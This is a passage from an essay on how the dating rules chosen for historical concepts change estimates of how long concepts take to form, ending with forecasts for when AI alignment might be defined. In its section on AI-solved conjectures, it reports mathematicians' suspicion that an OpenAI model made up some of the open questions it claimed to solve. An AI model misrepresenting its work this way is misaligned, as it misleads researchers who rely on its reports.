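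It seems strange that one relationship should have two different strengths, 2/3 and 1/3. They differ because averaging two parents reduces the spread of their heights. If we measure each height in units of its own spread, both strengths become about 0.47. Galton published this general idea in 1888, calling it "co-relation", with examples such as height and the length of the forearm, for which he found 0.8. In 1896 Karl Pearson gave the formula that statisticians still use:

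r = (1/n) Σ ((x − x̄)/sₓ) ((y − ȳ)/s_y)

Here x̄ and ȳ are the two averages, sₓ and s_y are the spreads, and the sum covers n pairs of measurements. If people who are above average in x also tend to be above average in y, most of the products are positive and r is too.

The disputed precursor is Auguste Bravais, a French physicist. In 1846 he studied errors in the position of a point and wrote an equation with a term that we would now interpret as a correlation. Pearson credited him with the fundamental theorems of correlation in 1896, but withdrew most of the credit in 1920. Stephen Stigler's *The History of Statistics* (1986) credits Galton with the decisive step. This seems right, because Bravais's errors were related only through the observations he had used to calculate the point's coordinates, and he had no interest in how strongly they were related. Galton also worked independently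 of Bravais, so Bravais fails the test of influence as well.

### Causal effect

Correlation doesn't show what would happen if we changed something. Suppose a drug adds two years to every patient's life. Patients with a mild illness live 10 years without it and 12 with it, and those with a severe illness live 2 years without it and 4 with it. If doctors give it only to the severely ill, the patients who take it live 4 years and the others live 10, so the drug seems to shorten life by six years even though its causal effect is to add two.

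The longest history of this concept starts with David Hume, where Hacking's history ended. In 1739 Hume argued that we never observe a necessary connection between a cause and its effect, only that the effect regularly follows the cause. In 1748 he added that without the cause, the effect would never have existed. He presented this as a restatement of his definition, but it is a different idea because it concerns something that didn't happen. Statisticians later made this second idea precise.

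In a 1923 study of field trials, the Polish statistician Jerzy Neyman supposed that each plot has a potential yield for every crop variety, although we can observe only one of them. If Y₁ is a plot's yield with a new variety and Y₀ is its yield with the old one, the effect of the new variety on that plot is Y₁ − Y₀. We can never calculate this effect for a single plot, but we can estimate its average across plots by assigning varieties at random. Neyman wrote the study in Polish, and the relevant part did not appear in English until 1990. However, he used the same idea in an English paper of 1935, and specialists in experiments continued to use it.

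In 1974, Donald Rubin applied this definition to studies without random assignment, defining the effect of one treatment compared with another as the difference between what would have happened to the same person under each. From the 1990s, Judea Pearl used diagrams of causes to work out when such effects can be calculated from ordinary data. He distinguished P(Y | X), the probability of Y among people who happen to have X, from P(Y | do(X)), the probability of Y if we gave everyone X. Pearl regards his models as more basic and derives Rubin's quantities from them, while Rubin found the diagrams unhelpful.

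Rubin's work counts as an extension under the earlier test, because Neyman's definition still worked for experiments. A history that starts with field trials can therefore end in 1923, while Rubin's work should move the end date of one that starts with Hume's general question about causes. But Hume was asking what a cause is and how we can know about one, while Neyman wanted to know how much more grain a variety would produce. Canguilhem would probably have called these different problems, in which case there would be no long history of causal effect starting with Hume.

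### The dates for the three cases

For probability, Pascal and Fermat began the first sustained work on the division of stakes in 1654, but Luca Pacioli had published a version of the problem, with a wrong answer, in 1494. Joseph Doob's major textbook of 1953 treated Kolmogorov's framework as standard, so the framework had been accepted by then.

George Udny Yule did the same for correlation in a 1911 textbook. The revision date for correlation could be 1904, when Charles Spearman introduced a rank-based coefficient, though this was arguably an extension rather than a revision. Paul Holland still had to argue for Rubin's approach to causal effect in 1986, and a textbook by Guido Imbens and Rubin presented it systematically in 2015. Acceptance probably came between those dates, at least among statisticians.

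| Marker | Probability | Correlation | Causal effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem date | 1654, Pascal and Fermat, or 1494, Pacioli (disputed) | 1877, Galton | 1739, Hume, or 1923, Neyman (disputed) |
| Precursor date | First century BC, Cicero, or fourteenth century, Oresme (disputed) | 1846, Bravais (disputed) | 1748, Hume (disputed) |
| Formulation date | 1662, *Port-Royal Logic*, or 1713, Bernoulli (disputed) | 1888, Galton | 1923, Neyman |
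| Definition date | 1933, Kolmogorov, or 1812, Laplace (disputed) | 1896, Pearson | 1974, Rubin, or 1923, Neyman (disputed) |
| Acceptance date | By 1953 | By 1911 | Between 1986 and 2015 (disputed) |
| Revision date | 1933, Kolmogorov, or still ahead (disputed) | 1904, Spearman (disputed) | 1990s, Pearl, or still ahead (disputed) |

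## How the durations compare

The concept of causal effect took 276 years to form if its history runs from Hume in 1739 to the textbook of 2015, but less than a year if Neyman both stated and defined it in 1923. The durations for the other seven concepts from physics, mathematics and statistics also vary widely with the dates chosen. The table gives the shortest and longest duration for each concept, using all proposed dates, including disputed ones. It leaves out revision dates because some revisions may be yet to happen, which would leave the durations with no upper limit.

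For the energy quantum, entropy, computability and causal effect, at least one choice of dates puts formulation and definition in the same year. Dividing by a duration of zero is impossible, so the table lists the shortest nonzero duration for each.

| Concept | Shortest, in years | Longest, in years | Ratio | Marker that moves the result most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy quantum | 2 (1906 to 1908) | 66 (1859 to 1925) | 33 | Problem date |
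| Energy conservation | 5 (1842 to 1847) | 181 (1686 to 1867) | 36 | Precursor date |
| Entropy | 10 (1865 to 1875) | 73 (1824 to 1897) | 7 | Problem or precursor date (both 1824) |
| Derivative | 139 (1684 to 1823) | more than 2,000 (third century BC to after 1870) | more than 14 | Problem date |
| Computability | 5 (1931 to 1936) | 280 (1666 to 1946) | 56 | Precursor date |
| Probability | 99 (1713 to 1812) | about 2,000 (first century BC to 1953) | about 20 | Precursor date |
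| Correlation | 8 (1888 to 1896) | 65 (1846 to 1911) | 8 | Precursor date |
| Causal effect | 51 (1923 to 1974) | 276 (1739 to 2015) | 5 | Problem date |

In all eight cases, the choice of start date can change the duration by more years than the choice of end date. The last column shows which marker gives the earliest start. If we use only the better-supported date for each marker, this pattern may not hold for entropy and the derivative, because their acceptance dates are so uncertain.

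Some of the largest ratios depend on a single doubtful date. Computability has a ratio of 56 only if Leibniz counts as a precursor. Without him, the longest duration is 46 years, from Hilbert's 1900 question to 1946, and the ratio is about 9.

### Three fixed rules

Comparing concepts makes more sense if the same start and end markers are used for all of them. The next table does this with three different pairs of markers, using the better-supported date wherever there is a choice. When we know only that a concept was accepted by a certain year, the earliest possible date of acceptance is the year it was defined.

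| Concept | Precursor to acceptance | Problem to definition | Formulation to definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy quantum | 34 | 47 | 0 |
| Energy conservation | 161 to 181 | 47 | 5 |
| Entropy | 51 to 73 | 41 | 11 |
| Derivative | more than 240 | 193 | 139 |
| Computability | 270 to 280 | 8 | 0 |
| Probability | about 2,000 | 279 | 271 |
| Correlation | 50 to 65 | 19 | 8 |
| Causal effect | 238 to 267 | 235 | 51 |
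| **Median** | **200 to 224** | **47** | **9.5** |

With eight cases, the median is the average of the middle two durations. It falls from at least 200 years to less than ten when the dating rule changes, although the concepts stay the same.

Disputes over particular dates, such as those for Planck, Bhāskara and Hume, affect the durations much less than the rule for choosing the start and end. The median from problem to definition is 44 years if every dispute is settled to make the durations as short as possible, and 58 years if every dispute is settled the opposite way. The same two approaches give medians of 2.5 and 18 years from formulation to definition, and about 106 and 224 years from precursor to acceptance. These three ranges don't overlap, and two people who accept all the same dates but use different rules can get medians that differ by a factor of twenty.

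Physics has the shortest median under all three rules. Its median is 47 years from problem to definition, compared with 235 for statistics, and 5 years from formulation to definition, compared with 51. The order of mathematics and statistics depends on the rule. The two mathematical concepts average about 100 years from problem to definition, well below statistics, but about 70 from formulation to definition, above statistics. The 100-year average isn't representative of either concept, since computability took 8 years and the derivative took 193.

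Even the short durations for the physics concepts may have little to do with their field. The five concepts with problem dates of 1800 or later took 8 to 47 years to reach a definition, while the three with earlier problem dates took 193 to 279 years. All three physics concepts are in the later group, but so are computability and correlation, which took less time than any of them.

These eight cases can't establish an average duration because they weren't drawn at random, and there is no complete list of concepts to draw from. Even a random sample of eight would give only a rough estimate. The true median would lie between the second-smallest and second-largest values in about 93 per cent of such samples. For the time from problem to definition, those values are 19 and 235 years.

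### Seventeen years in medicine

Durations can be hard to compare even when the events leave dated records, so the vagueness of ideas may not be the only problem. In medical research, ethics committees, journals and drug regulators all record dates, and policymakers often hear that research takes an average of 17 years to reach patients. But *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that measured such delays and found that few of them were comparable.

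Some studies measured from the date an ethics committee approved a trial, and others from the date researchers registered or published the trial, or patented or first synthesised a drug. They measured to publication, a clinical guideline, approval by the US regulator or the point when a paper became highly cited. Only one study measured to the point when doctors used the result.

Three sources nevertheless arrived at 17 years. Balas and Boren added together other people's estimates for the separate stages between original research and use in practice. Grant and colleagues traced papers on newborn care back through four generations of citations, which spanned 13 to 21 years. Wratschko gave 17 years as the upper limit for the time from discovering a drug to selling it. Morris and colleagues suspect that the agreement is partly an artefact, because citation indexes and people's memories go back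 only so far. This makes longer delays hard to measure, so the estimates bunch together below that limit. *How long does biomedical research take*, a later study, adds that the three estimates covered different but overlapping parts of the process.

Adding the durations of separate stages can give a misleading total. One of the estimates in Balas and Boren's total was a range of 6 to 13 years, and allowing for it raises the total from 17 years to as many as 23. The review also lists a study of AIDS trials that found a median of 2.6 years from registration to completion, 1.4 from completion to submission and 0.8 from submission to publication. These add up to 4.8 years, but the median from registration to publication was 5.5. The median of a whole process needn't equal the sum of the medians of its parts, so a historian can't get a typical duration for concepts by adding a median for discovery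 to one for acceptance.

The choice affected estimates of the return on research. Economists had estimated that British research on heart disease returned 9 per cent a year in better health, assuming a delay of 17 years. The estimate rose to 13 per cent with a delay of 10 years and fell to 6 per cent with a delay of 25 years.

Enough effort can also shorten delays. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examines why a vaccine might take 17 months rather than 17 years. But the 17 months start when the new virus appears, and counting from the first research on the vaccine's technology would give a much longer delay.

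The medical studies show that we still have to choose markers even when the records are good. They also show that matching durations are weak evidence of a common pattern. If one historian reports a century for one concept and another reports a century for the next, they may not have measured the same thing.

### Uncertain dates

A fixed rule still leaves dates that nobody can pin to a year. Suppose the start lies between *a* and *b* and the end between *c* and *d*. The shortest possible duration runs from the latest start to the earliest end, and the longest runs from the earliest start to the latest end, so the duration lies between

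*c* − *b* and *d* − *a*

Clausius formulated entropy in 1854 or 1865, and judging by the textbooks of Maxwell and Planck, it was accepted between 1875 and 1897. The time from formulation to acceptance was therefore at least 1875 − 1865 = 10 years and at most 1897 − 1854 = 43 years. When the ranges for a concept's start and end overlap, subtracting the latest start from the earliest end gives a negative number. The shortest duration is then set to zero, since a concept can't be accepted before it exists.

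Statisticians call such data doubly interval-censored, because they know both the start and the end only to within an interval. *Bayesian semiparametric inference for multivariate doubly-interval-censored data* (2011) gives the time from HIV infection to a diagnosis of AIDS as a common example. *HIV dynamics and natural history studies* (2011) uses data from patients who reported at each clinic visit whether they had started treatment since the last one. Treatment began at an unknown time *H* between two visits, and the drugs suppressed the virus at an unknown time *V* between two others. The quantity of interest is *V* − *H*.

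The usual method takes each possible start in turn and asks how likely it is that a case starting then would end within the known range. *Estimating the duration of RT-PCR positivity for SARS-CoV-2* (2025) does this for how long people test positive for the coronavirus. Apart from a day's difference in counting, the calculation is

Σ Pr(*c* − *s* ≤ *D* ≤ *d* − *s*), summed over every start *s* from *a* to *b*

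where *D* is the duration and every start is equally likely. Statisticians then look for the distribution of *D* that makes the data from all the patients most probable. *Estimation of the incubation time distribution* (2023) does so without assuming any particular shape for the distribution, but notes that one of the standard algorithms is harder to apply when both ends are uncertain.

For entropy, it's better to report two durations, 21 to 43 years from 1854 and 10 to 32 from 1865, than to use these methods to go beyond the outer limits. If every year in each range were equally likely, and the start told us nothing about the end, there would be an even chance that the duration lay between 21 and 32 years. But nobody thinks that Clausius formulated entropy in 1860. Historians know both of his dates exactly and disagree only about which one counts. A patient's infection happened on one particular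 day, which more frequent tests would have narrowed down, but historians can't settle on 1854 or 1865 just by reading more.

The acceptance date is censored, but it violates another usual assumption. The HIV study assumes that the timing of visits gives no information about the patient except that the event fell between two of them. But authors tend to write textbooks once a subject has settled, so a textbook's date is itself evidence about acceptance.

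### Conjectures before and after 2025

Conjectures don't have most of these difficulties, and *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* (Bergal, 2020) measures how long they stay open. Bergal published it for AI Impacts, a group that studies how quickly AI may develop. In 2014 AI Impacts collected the conjectures it found on Wikipedia, with the dates they were posed and resolved, and in 2020 it updated the ones whose status had changed.

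Many conjectures were still open, and leaving them out would have made the typical duration look too short. The study therefore used the Kaplan–Meier method, which counts each open conjecture for as long as it has been observed. In an example with four conjectures, mathematicians prove one after 50 years and another after 100, while the other two are still open after 60 and 150 years. The first proof leaves 3/4 unresolved at 50 years. The conjecture observed for only 60 years then drops out of the calculation, leaving two. One of these is proved at 100 years, so the estimated share still unresolved is 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. The two proved conjectures alone average 75 years, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate of the median, the time by which half are resolved, is 100 years.

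The real curve closely followed an exponential with a half-life of 117 years, which the study's summary rounds to about 100. At that rate, an open conjecture has about a 0.6 per cent chance of being resolved each year, however old it is. The fit omitted the last point, at 750 years, because the share unresolved was zero and the spreadsheet function can't take the logarithm of zero. Bergal judged that this point fitted reasonably well anyway, which seems right, since the fitted curve has fallen to about 1 per cent by then.

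The study lists possible biases in its data. People may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if it was solved, and they are probably more likely to remember one solved recently. Especially hard conjectures may also be more famous. The data contain few points from the last hundred years.

This result describes 2020, and AI systems have since changed the rate. In October 2025 Ernest Ryu used ChatGPT to settle a question about optimisation that Yurii Nesterov had posed 42 years earlier, as Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* recounts. The following May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which dated from 1946. In September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about the motion of fluids, which had been open for roughly 90 years according to the company's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). On 20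 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Bernhard Riemann had proposed the hypothesis 167 years earlier.

Each of these ages is plausible by itself, since with a half-life of 117 years, 37 per cent of conjectures would stay open longer than the Riemann hypothesis did. But it is surprising that all of these conjectures were resolved within about thirteen months. The seven Millennium Prize Problems make a fair test because the Clay Mathematics Institute chose them in 2000, before anyone knew which would be solved. Six were still open in the summer of 2026. If each had a 0.6 per cent chance of being solved in a given year, one of the six should be solved about every 28 years, but two were solved in eleven weeks. The chance of a solution evidently depends on the year as well as on the problem,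 so the half-life of 117 years describes how fast people used to resolve famous conjectures and is a poor guide to how fast the rest will be resolved.

It is too early to replace that number with another, because we don't know how many problems the models attempted. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) counts 372 problems in the company's October release. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the model failed on thousands of others, and that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish them. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs that a computer can check. Some mathematicians suspect that the model made up some of the questions, in which case those questions had hardly been open.

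### Dating a proof and dating a concept

People also disagree about the end date for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. People who had rerun the computer checks certified that the proof was correct in the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published the day after the proof's release. But the Clay Institute has not decided whether to award its prize, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to be something people can share and understand. By that standard, the end date is still in the future. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes a 265-page account of the ideas behind the proof, which still lacks readable arguments for several steps.

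Including the time mathematicians need to understand the proof makes very little difference to the duration, although it resembles the choice between definition and acceptance. If they need ten years, the duration rises from 167 years to 177, or 6 per cent. By contrast, the longest duration for each of the eight concepts is at least five times the shortest.

Conjectures are easier to date because they have a posing date and their wording stays fixed. Everyone who worked on the Riemann hypothesis after 1859 was trying to prove the same statement, and the computer checks compared Alpöge's theorem with that statement. People forming a concept change what they are looking for, so a historian has to decide which earlier work was about the same thing and which later definition was good enough. Records of conjectures contain mistakes too, but people can correct them. In December 2025, two enthusiasts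 announced that AI had solved an open Erdős problem, and within hours someone pointed out that Erdős had resolved it himself in 1977 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*).

The rapid solution of conjectures doesn't yet show that concepts now form faster. Many researchers expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to require new theories. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026), James Maynard of Oxford says it is too early to tell how much of the proof is a conceptual breakthrough and how much relies on existing techniques.

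### Concepts missing from the list

AI Impacts could include open conjectures because people had written them down. All eight concepts in the tables have definitions that specialists use, so the tables leave out concepts that people are still struggling to form and those that people gave up on before anyone could state them. A historian would have trouble finding the abandoned ones, since an idea that never became clear seldom gets a name to look up.

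Statisticians call a missing case of this kind truncated rather than censored, because its value lies outside the observable range and it never gets onto the list. *R packages for the statistical analysis of doubly truncated data* (2020) describes data truncated at both ends. Truncation can make slow processes look fast. If half of all attempts to form a concept succeed in 50 years and the other half never succeed, a list of successes has a median of 50 years and doesn't show that any attempts failed.

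Truncation may also explain part of the difference between the older and newer concepts. A concept whose problem dates from 1877 can't have taken 279 years to finish, because only 149 have passed. Even the earliest of the five later problem dates, 1800, allows at most 226. Any equally slow concepts from the nineteenth century are still unfinished, so they aren't in the table. But some of the speedup is probably real, since far more people were doing science by then. The physicist Edward Witten makes a similar point about the Yang–Mills problem, another Millennium problem. An OpenAI model solved the first half of it by building on Tadeusz Balaban's work from the 1980s. "If there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s," Witten says in Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy*.

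Relying on famous cases, by contrast, makes the durations look too long. People write books about probability and the derivative partly because those concepts took so long to form, and writers who want to show that concepts form slowly choose these examples. Historians have little to argue about when one person stated and defined a concept in the same paper. The missing failures make the durations look too short, but there is no reason to expect the two errors to cancel.

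The ratios in the first table are probably too high for the same reason. Historians have argued over when most of these eight concepts began, and each argument added another candidate date. An ordinary concept, with one paper that everyone cites, would have a much smaller range.

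## How the dates change an estimate for alignment

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum estimated that alignment would take another 25 to 35 years. The commenter argued that new fields need at least 30 to 40 years and that alignment is 10 to 15 years old, "depending on when we start counting".

The subtraction gives 15 to 30 years, because the smallest remainder is 30 − 15 and the largest is 40 − 10. The answer would be 25 to 35 if the field were five years old. But the starting point matters more than this slip. If we count from 2001, alignment is 25 years old in 2026, and the same argument leaves 5 to 15 years. If we count from 1960, researchers should have finished between 1990 and 2000. The 30 to 40 years for other fields also depend on when those fields began.

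### When alignment began

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned in *Science* about machines too fast for us to interrupt. Before starting one, he wrote, we should be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Alignment researchers often quote this remark, which is close to the modern statement of the problem, but it appeared in an article about automation and no research programme followed from it. The statistician I. J. Good may be a better precursor if the test is influence, because Yudkowsky has long cited Good's 1965 essay on machines that design better machines. Choosing Good would change the elapsed time by only five years.

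Sustained work began around 2001, when Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI*. He didn't call the problem alignment, so searching for the word would give too late a start date. The first general statements came with the research agendas of 2014 to 2016. MIRI's 2014 agenda called a smarter-than-human system aligned if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. In 2016 researchers at Google, OpenAI and elsewhere published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which dealt with more ordinary accidents, such as a cleaning robot knocking over a vase because its instructions didn't forbid it. Canguilhem might have asked whether the two publications addressed the same problem.

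| Marker | Alignment | Years elapsed by 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Precursor date | 1960, Wiener, or 1965, Good (disputed) | 66 or 61 |
| Problem date | About 2001, Yudkowsky | 25 |
| Formulation date | 2014, MIRI, or 2016 (disputed) | 12 or 10 |
| Definition, acceptance and revision dates | Still ahead | Censored |

The start could be even later. *How hard a problem is alignment?* argues that before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, most of the field was thinking about AI in general, or about systems that learn by trial and error. Few researchers were thinking about large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots. If aligning language models is a new problem, it is about four years old.

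Another research agenda would not be enough to set a definition date for alignment. In a conversation with Elizabeth posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, Alex, who studies agent foundations, the mathematical theory of systems that pursue goals, discusses how a field gets its first shared framework. He expects someone in his field to publish one that makes everybody think, "Oh yeah, they nailed it. Let's go with this." His examples are Turing's machines and Claude Shannon's mathematical definition of information. He doesn't expect the framework to win acceptance by predicting experiments. When Elizabeth asks whether agent foundations has reduced anyone's confusion yet, he says no. He also concedes that people can feel less confused while their beliefs still make no sense, so agreement alone would not show that a definition was adequate.

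An adequate definition of alignment would have to let us decide cases that nobody had considered when writing it. Two AI systems might behave identically in every test and differently afterwards, and the definition should let us explain why only one is aligned. It should also let us decide whose intentions count when developers and users want different things. If we called a system aligned when it never does harm, we would repeat Baltzer's mistake with polyhedra, since we could apply the definition only after seeing whether the system did harm.

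The 2026 post contains one candidate. It gives a one-sentence condition for a safe steam engine, that the pressure must never get high enough to burst the boiler, and suggests a similarly short one for alignment: a language model should almost never take on a character with superhuman ability whose final goals are anything other than benevolence towards all of humanity. The post leaves open how to achieve this. To test this condition, we would also need a way to identify a model's character and final goals.

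The calculations that follow estimate when alignment might get an adequate definition, which could be long before anyone can build an aligned system. A definition would not solve the problem, just as P versus NP has a precise statement and is still open.

### Subtracting the years already spent

The forum argument depends on knowing roughly how long a concept takes to form. If it takes *D* years and *t* have passed, *D* − *t* remain. This works only if *D* and *t* are measured from the same kind of event.

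Suppose a forecaster learns that concepts typically take 200 years from the first precursor to acceptance. Alignment's first research agenda is 12 years old, so the forecaster concludes that 188 years remain. But the 200 years include the time from each old concept's precursor to its first general statement, and the forecaster has left out the equivalent period for alignment, the 54 years between Wiener and MIRI. Counting from Wiener makes alignment 66 years old and leaves 134 years.

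This mistake is easy to make because historians have had centuries to find precursors for calculus, while people in a young field remember when its first institutions opened. Soares used Archimedes to illustrate how slowly concepts form. He didn't subtract the years already spent on alignment to estimate how many remain, but a reader who did would have to count those years from someone like Wiener.

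Even with consistent dates, the estimate for alignment depends on which start and end we choose. Based on the medians for the eight historical concepts, 134 years or more remain if we count from precursors to acceptance. If we count from the problem date to a definition, 22 years remain, because the median was 47 years and 25 have passed. The median time from formulation to definition was 9.5 years, so by that measure alignment should have had a definition by about 2024.

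Passing the median doesn't mean that a definition of alignment is about to arrive, because the median includes concepts that took less than 12 years, and alignment has already taken that long. Only three of the eight concepts took longer than 12 years from formulation to definition. They took 51, 139 and 271 years. If alignment took 139 years, like the middle case, it would be defined in 2153. Three cases are very weak evidence for such a date, but they are more relevant than the median.

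Subtraction also gives no useful probability. If 22 years remain, the chance of finishing within ten is zero, and if five remain, the chance is 100 per cent. To get a probability in between, a forecaster has to say how much durations vary.

### A constant chance each year

A second model gives a concept the same chance of completion every year. With a half-life of *h* years, the chance that a concept still unfinished today will be finished within ten years is

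1 − 2^(−10/*h*)

The chance is 29 per cent if the half-life is 20 years, 6 per cent if it is 117 years (the figure for mathematical conjectures), and 2 per cent if it is 300 years. The chance is the same whether alignment began with Wiener, Yudkowsky or MIRI, because the formula does not include the elapsed time.

But the estimate still depends on the dates if a forecaster takes the half-life from the historical concepts. Depending on how we date them, their median duration is 9.5, 47 or 200 years. Used as half-lives, these durations give chances of 52, 14 and 3 per cent, respectively.

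The assumption of a constant rate is also doubtful for concepts. If work accumulates, as it did when mathematicians used the derivative for 150 years before defining it well, the chance of forming the concept in a given year should rise over time. But if we don't know the half-life, a long failure should also lower our estimate of that chance, because it can be a sign that the problem is harder than people thought.

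Suppose we start out thinking that half-lives of 20, 117 and 300 years are equally likely. Alignment would have had a 42 per cent chance of remaining without a definition for 25 years if the half-life were 20 years, and a 94 per cent chance if it were 300. The 25 years without a definition therefore lower the probability of the 20-year half-life from 33 to 19 per cent. Averaging over the three half-lives with their updated probabilities gives a 9 per cent chance of a definition in the next ten years. That chance would be 5 per cent if alignment had gone 66 years without a definition, and 10 per cent if it had gone 12. The start date now matters a little, although the true rate is still constant.

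### A chance that depends on the elapsed time

A third model assumes no knowledge of the typical duration at all. It treats the present as a random moment in the life of the problem. We are then equally likely to be a tenth of the way through, halfway or nine tenths. If *t* years have passed, the problem will end within ten more only if we are already at least *t*/(*t* + 10) of the way through. The chance of this is

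1 − *t*/(*t* + 10) = 10/(*t* + 10)

The formula is scale-free, meaning it gives the same answer in months as in years. Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derived a formula of this kind by modifying Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of an event from how often it has happened before. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* points out that Laplace's own rule gives almost the same equation as the argument the astrophysicist Richard Gott used to estimate how long humanity will survive.

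The estimate depends heavily on the start date. The chance of a definition within ten years is 13 per cent if alignment is 66 years old, 29 per cent if it is 25 and 45 per cent if it is 12. At any age, there is an even chance that the work will take at least as long again as it has already taken, so the median date for a definition is 2092 if we count from Wiener and 2038 if we count from MIRI.

The scale-free model predicts fewer remaining years for a younger field, whereas the forum commenter would expect more, by subtracting the elapsed years from the total. Subtraction assumes that we know the total, so each year that passes leaves one less to wait. When we know nothing about the total, as in the scale-free model, each year without success is evidence that the total is large.

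| Alignment begins | Subtraction from 47 years | Constant rate, half-life of 117 years | Scale-free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 19 years overdue | 6% | 13% |
| 2001 | 22 years left | 6% | 29% |
| 2014 | 35 years left | 6% | 45% |

The scale-free model is least believable for new problems. If the problem of aligning language models began in 2022, its chance of being over within ten years is 71 per cent under the model. For a problem that is one year old, the chance is 91 per cent. A forecaster could therefore raise the estimate just by describing the latest version of alignment as a new problem. The model also does not account for the well-known fact that hard research problems rarely take only a year or two.

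### Davidson's start dates

Forecasts of AI itself have the same difficulty. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a 2021 report for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson estimated the chance that researchers would develop artificial general intelligence (AGI) by the end of 2036. He defined AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. The report doesn't cover alignment, but its method applies to any long research effort that hasn't yet succeeded.

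Davidson began with Laplace's rule, treating each year as a trial. After *n* years without success, the rule gives next year a chance of 1/(*n* + 2). People usually date the start of AI as a field to a 1956 conference at Dartmouth College. By 2020 there had been 64 years without success, so the rule gave a 20 per cent chance of AGI in the following 16 years. But applied in 1956, the same rule would have given a 91 per cent chance of AGI within ten years, because it assigns a 50 per cent chance to the first year.

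Davidson therefore let the forecaster choose the chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/*N*, his preferred settings give a chance of 1/(*N* + *n*) for the next year after *n* years of failure. He then varied the start date. The table shows his estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036.

| Start date | First-year chance of 1/50 | 1/100 | 1/300 | 1/1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5000 BC | 0.23% | 0.22% | 0.22% | 0.20% |
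| 1650 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| 1945 | 11% | 8.4% | 4.1% | 1.5% |
| 1956 | 12% | 8.9% | 4.2% | 1.5% |
| 2000 | 19% | 12% | 4.8% | 1.5% |

People could first afford a computer about as powerful as a brain around 2000, and he dates the first digital computer to 1945. Philosophers began trying to represent thought with symbols around 1650. The case for 5000 BC is that people have always tried to automate their work.

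Moving the start from 1956 to 2000 matters much less in the right-hand columns. Someone who expected AGI to be very hard learns little from another 44 years of failure. With a first-year chance of 1/300, the chance for 2021 is 1/364 if we start in 1956 and 1/320 if we start in 2000. With Laplace's first-year chance of 1/2, those figures would be 1/66 and 1/22.

Davidson thought the estimates for 5000 BC were misleading because they count a Bronze Age year the same as a year of modern research. He tried weighting each year by population, economic growth or technological progress. The roughly 7,000 years before 1956 then counted as 139 to 220 modern ones. With a first-year chance of 1/100, this raised the estimate from 0.22 per cent to between 4 and 5 per cent.

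This is a good way to treat Wiener. Davidson's criterion for a start date is that failure before it should be very weak evidence about the chance of success afterwards. Almost nobody worked on alignment between 1960 and 2001, so the lack of a solution by 2001 was weak evidence about how hard the problem was. If each of those 41 years counts as a tenth of a later year, alignment is about 29 years old. The scale-free chance is then 26 per cent, close to the 29 per cent we get by ignoring Wiener.

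We can also apply Davidson's formula directly to alignment. With a first-year chance of 1/*N*, there is an even chance of success within *N* − 1 years, so we can choose *N* to match any median duration *M*. After *t* years without a definition, the chance of one within the next ten is

10/(*M* + *t* + 10)

| Median expected at the start | 66 years elapsed | 25 years | 12 years |
|---|---|---|---|
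| 0 (the scale-free model) | 13% | 29% | 45% |
| 9.5 years | 12% | 22% | 32% |
| 47 years | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| 117 years | 5% | 7% | 7% |
| 200 years | 4% | 4% | 5% |

The scale-free model is the special case in which we expected no delay at all, which is why its forecasts for new problems are optimistic. The constant-rate model belongs to the same family, and assumes a forecaster so sure of the yearly chance of success that no amount of failure would change their estimate.

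A consistent forecaster has to use the same markers for alignment as for the old concepts, so only some cells in this table can be used. The median of 200 years runs from precursors to acceptance, so it should be paired with the 66 years since Wiener, which gives a 4 per cent chance of an accepted definition by 2036. Pairing the 47 years from problem to definition with the 25 years since 2001 gives 12 per cent. Pairing the 9.5 years from formulation to definition with the 12 years since MIRI's agenda gives 32 per cent. The highest of these estimates is still eight times the lowest. Part of this difference is legitimate, because acceptance comes later than definition.

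All these calculations count calendar years, but the amount of work done in a year varies widely. In a growing field, counting labour instead makes the start date almost irrelevant. The 2026 post estimates that Apollo and the rocketry behind it took about 3.5 million person-years, of which the pioneers of 1903 to 1945 contributed around 300. It puts alignment at 3,600 to 27,000 person-years so far, using rough estimates by AI models, and suggests the field is growing by about 20 per cent a year. At that rate the total would be six times as large in ten years, and the scale-free formula, applied to labour, would give an 84 per cent chance of success whatever the start date. That seems far too high. Davidson's estimate for AGI rose less, from 4 to 8 per cent, when he counted growth in researcher-years instead of calendar years. A reply to the 2026 post adds that a year of research achieves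 more now than it did in the 1800s, because researchers have better tools and share results faster. AI systems could add labour faster still. In July 2026, as Fortune (2026) reported, Alpöge used Claude to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller had posed in 1939. The conjecture said that formulas of a certain kind never send two starting points to the same place. Alpöge's counterexample sends three to the same place, which anyone can check by calculation. Checking a proposed definition of alignment is much harder, because we can recognise a missing idea when someone points it out but can't easily confirm that nothing is missing. A thousandfold increase in AI labour might therefore shorten the wait for a definition by a much smaller factor.

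### Whether old concepts are a guide at all

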